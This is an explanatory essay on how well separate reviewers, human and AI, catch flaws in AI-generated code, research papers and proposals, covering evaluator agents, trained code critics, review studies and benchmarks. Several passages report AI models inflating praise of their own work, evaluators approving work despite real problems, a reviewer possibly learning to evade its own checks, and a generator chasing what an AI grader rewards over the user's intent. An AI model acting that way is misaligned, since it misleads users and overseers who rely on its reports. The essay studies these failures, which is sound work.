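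For the bank program, the standard might be that every payment in the bank's files appears exactly once in the accounts. The reviewer could import a real month of files, compare the totals with the bank statement, and send the program back if they differ. A month with twelve equal rent payments would expose the duplicate rule, even if the reviewer had the same weights as the generator and thought the rule was sensible. A reviewer that checked only for clean, well-documented code would probably approve the program.

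### Evaluator agents

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a system in March 2026 in which three Claude agents build an application over several hours. Rajasekaran had noticed that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test gives a clear yes or no. The system therefore gives the judging to a separate agent:

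1. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out detailed technical decisions, because a wrong one would affect everything built on it.
2. Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify the result. The evaluator reviews this proposal, and the two agents revise it until they agree on a "contract".
3. The generator builds that part and checks its own work.
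4. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, and also tests the database and the connections between parts.
5. The evaluator grades the result on several criteria, including functionality and code quality. If any grade is below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator receives detailed feedback.

The contract lets the reviewer object to a plan before the generator writes any code, when the plan is still easy to change.

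Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent by asking both for a program for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls because their definitions weren't properly connected to the part that ran the game. This flaw is structural because it spans two parts of the program, and nothing on the screen showed where it was. The games in the three-agent version were playable.

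But that version cost more than 20 times as much and also had a planner and ten stages of work. Rajasekaran designed the system and judged the results, and this was one comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

A later run, in which the agents used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to build a music production program, gives more direct evidence. The evaluator reviewed the program only after the generator had finished building it. It reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the next round, it found that the record button didn't record anything. These are missing requirements, which every reviewer in Song's experiments was bad at finding. But this evaluator had a specification that listed the missing features, so it could check the program against it.

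The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment to work this well. Early versions found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. They also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote the instructions over several rounds. Making a separate evaluator skeptical was still far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

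Even the adjusted evaluator missed bugs in features that took several steps to reach. The finished game maker also didn't make clear that users had to create characters and objects before filling a level. The single agent's program had the same fault. Rajasekaran attributed this fault to the model's weak sense of how people use a product, which a second agent running the same model would presumably share.

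In a related experiment on web design, the generator had to decide after each evaluation whether to refine its current design or try a completely different one. On its tenth attempt at a website for a Dutch art museum, it replaced a polished page with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. So a model can abandon its plan when its instructions explicitly include that option.

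The criteria also influenced the designs in ways Rajasekaran hadn't intended. They included the phrase "museum quality", which pushed different designs toward a similar look. Rajasekaran often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

### Trained critics

Instead of writing instructions for a general model, a company can train a model specifically to review, as OpenAI did in 2024 with CriticGPT. People inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. People also compared critiques, and the model learned from their ratings which ones were better. OpenAI acknowledged that this work focused on errors a critic could point out in one place, while real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

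*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI later trained for everyday use, which can open any file in a project and run the code. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and specialized training improved it further. Wider access should help with flaws in how parts fit together, because the reviewer can follow a change into the code that depends on it.

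OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the expected value of reporting a finding as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the bank program swaps the day and month. Fixing the error now would save an hour. Checking the finding takes two minutes, and a false alarm would annoy the developer as much as losing another ten minutes. The expected value of reporting the error is 0.9 × 60 − 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 51 minutes, so the reviewer should report it.

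Now suppose the reviewer is only 30% sure that the duplicate rule drops real payments, and that checking takes half an hour of looking through old bank files. If fixing the flaw would still save an hour, the value of reporting it is 0.3 × 60 − 30 − 0.7 × 10 = −19 minutes, so the reviewer should not report it. Reporting becomes worthwhile only if fixing the flaw would save more than about two hours.

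A reviewer that follows the formula will leave out many doubts about a plan unless it recognizes how much harm they could do. The formula doesn't penalize structural flaws as such, but doubts about a plan are often tentative and slow to check. OpenAI's published results don't show how often reviewers leave out such doubts, because they cover how important the findings were, not whether they were local or structural.

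Developers can change the balance by asking for every possible finding instead of only the most certain ones. OpenAI wants a different balance for the automatic checks it uses to train coding models, which should catch as many mistakes as possible even if they raise false alarms. Those checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in everyday use often has to guess what the developer wanted.

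By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those comments led to a code change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on people's code. The reviewer also found a larger share of the known problems in people's code than in Codex's, and with less thinking time, the reviewer's performance fell faster on Codex's code.

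Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so these differences could mean the model misses the kinds of mistakes it makes. They could also mean the known problems in Codex's code were harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but they still watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks.

The known problems in the test are ones that an earlier AI reviewer raised and people confirmed. The test leaves out any flaw the earlier reviewer missed, so a high score is weak evidence that a reviewer can catch flaws that AI reviewers generally overlook. Trębacz and colleagues warn developers not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

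### What people find in code reviews

Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects that human reviewers found in nine industrial code reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% of the defects did not affect the program's visible behavior, but made the code harder to understand or change.

Earlier research found a similar pattern. In Siy and Votta's study of 130 inspection sessions, 60% of findings concerned how easy the code was to maintain, 18% were defects that would make the system fail, and 22% were false alarms. Excluding false alarms, maintenance accounted for 77%. O'Neill reported that 85% of findings from more than 3,000 inspections didn't affect the program's execution, but described the methods only vaguely.

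Given these figures, the number of comments is a poor measure of how well a review has tested the plan. If a program receives 40 valid comments, typically about 30 will concern maintenance, and the other ten may all be local errors. The maintenance comments aren't trivial, because badly organized code is expensive to maintain. The figures also don't establish that reviewers miss faults in what a program does, because such faults may make up only a quarter of all defects.

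Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code reviews with what they got. They watched 17 developers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the main reason for doing reviews, but only a small share of the comments were about defects, and those mainly concerned small logic errors in a few lines of code.

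The sample may understate how many defects the reviews found. Bacchelli and Bird drew the comments from 200 discussions with at least two comments each, so if an author fixed a bug without replying, the comment that reported it may not have been eligible. Even so, these reviewers were separate from the author and had a reason to look for faults, and most of their comments were about something other than defects.

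One likely reason is that reviewers have to understand a change before they can judge it. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding was the central difficulty in review, and that the tools mostly didn't help with it. Microsoft's review tool highlighted the changes in each changed file and let reviewers attach comments to selected code. This works for commenting on a wrong line, but reviewers can't select code that should be there and isn't. Nobody tested whether the layout influenced what reviewers noticed.

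### Planted errors in journal papers

Reviewers for scientific journals are usually strangers to the authors, and they can recommend rejection. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues published a test of 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The researchers sent each reviewer three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers helped only slightly.

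Schroter and colleagues concluded that editors shouldn't expect reviewers to find most major errors, particularly those that concern a study's context. However, the error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, a fault in the plan that can ruin a medical trial. Reviewers of medical research learn to check how a trial assigned its patients, so this plan probably broke a rule they already knew. If so, whether reviewers find a fault depends more here on what they compare the work with than on whether the fault is in the plan or its execution.

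AI reviewers of research have a similar imbalance. In 2025 Hyungyu Shin and colleagues compared the topics language models raised in reviews of research papers with those in 676 reviews by human experts. When the models criticized a paper, they focused more than the experts did on the technical validity of its methods and largely neglected its novelty. To judge novelty, a reviewer has to compare the paper with other research, whereas many technical faults are visible in the paper itself. But the study compared what reviewers wrote about, so it can't show how many flaws the models missed.

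Guijin Son and colleagues measured that more directly in 2025. They collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported were real. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to current models' performance. The test was also unusually hard, because the authors and, in most cases, the journal's reviewers had missed every error in it.

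### Judging a plan before anyone carries it out

A research proposal, unlike a finished paper, contains no results that might contradict its plan. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions, such as what research might help when defenses that do well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

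The experts often disagreed. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only revised scores that researchers gave with strong confidence. For the final test, they also required one proposal to score at least two points higher than the other. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time.

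The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, and none could be distinguished from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, even though Baig and colleagues had told them not to. This focus appeared to drive 42% of their choices when both proposals answered the same question, but only 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

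Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same set-up, it chose the experts' favorite in only about a quarter of the same-question pairs, where random guessing would probably have done better. The model seems to have consistently applied the wrong standard to those pairs. It apparently favored proposals that answered the question well, while the experts judged whether the research was worth doing.

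The mismatch argument applies here too, with the question in place of the author's plan. But a reviewer of the bank program needs to know what the landlord asked for, so hiding the request won't work in every case.

The 77% for humans measures agreement, and the experts could agree and still be wrong about which research would succeed. All ten came from two organizations in the same field. They also worked quickly, averaging six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it. Baig and colleagues analyzed recordings of the discussions and found that 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that only doing the research could settle, such as how well a technique would work in new situations.

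Choosing between two proposals is also a different task from finding the flaw in one. A model could notice a fatal assumption in each proposal and still choose differently from the experts, or it could pick the better proposal for being more ambitious without noticing the other's flaw.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench*, a much larger test of whether models can judge a plan before anyone spends time and computing power on it. They reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a major conference and labeled them with the soundness scores reviewers had given the papers. The size helps, but the labels come from reviewers. If reviewers overlook a certain kind of flaw, a model that also overlooks it will do well on the test.

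Models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent carried them out, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

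The TASTE study did not include Opus 5.5, and the two tests differ in many other ways, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But the contrast resembles the results from people searching databases, where quick feedback exposed bad plans. Sherburn also gave the models the problem to work on, and no experiment in the test would have revealed if it was not worth solving.

### What outside standards add

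Experiments, written requirements, tests, trial use and proof checkers all provide a standard for judging work that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. They can catch mistakes that a reviewer overlooks or treats too leniently. But each exposes only failures to meet its own standard, so a mistake shared by the work and the standard goes undetected.

Requirements help most with catching omissions, because a reviewer can check each item on a list instead of having to imagine what might be missing. In Rajasekaran's game maker, the contract for a single stage had 27 items. The list has to be written before the program, or the author may just describe what the program already does.

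But a list doesn't cover needs that nobody wrote down, such as handling refunds. Having a model write the list, as Rajasekaran did, saves the user time but may introduce the model's own assumptions. The team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that checking whether a coding agent's output matches the user's intent has become harder than producing the output.

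A test is more exact than a written requirement because the program either passes or fails. The bank program's duplicate rule passes its test because the test's author thought only about repeated files. Someone else's test might include two tenants who pay the same rent, but only if that person thought of the case.

A fixed standard also gives the generator a target other than the user's goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which may differ from what the user intended. This is a commentator's impression from using the model and reading other people's reactions, not a measurement. If it is right, a generator that revises its work until an AI evaluator approves could score steadily higher without getting closer to what the user wanted.

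Trial use depends less on foresight. A landlord who imports a month of payments will see that eleven rents are missing, even without having thought about duplicates. Rajasekaran played a game briefly and found that a wall was too high to jump over, although the evaluator had operated the program for much longer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its index of general capabilities.

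A trial covers only the situations that arise during it, so a landlord whose tenants all pay different rents wouldn't discover the duplicate rule. The person or agent running the trial must also be able to perceive the fault. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could check whether the music program's buttons worked but not whether the music sounded good. The only way to try out a research plan is to do the research.

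Proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest of these standards, but a valid proof may still prove the wrong theorem. This happened in late 2025 with problem 124 in an online collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, which found a proof and wrote it in Lean.

The proof was correct, but Aristotle had solved an easier problem than the one Erdős intended. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result. The harder version remained unsolved. Lean couldn't have revealed the difference because the condition was missing from the statement it checked, so someone had to go back to the third paper to find it.
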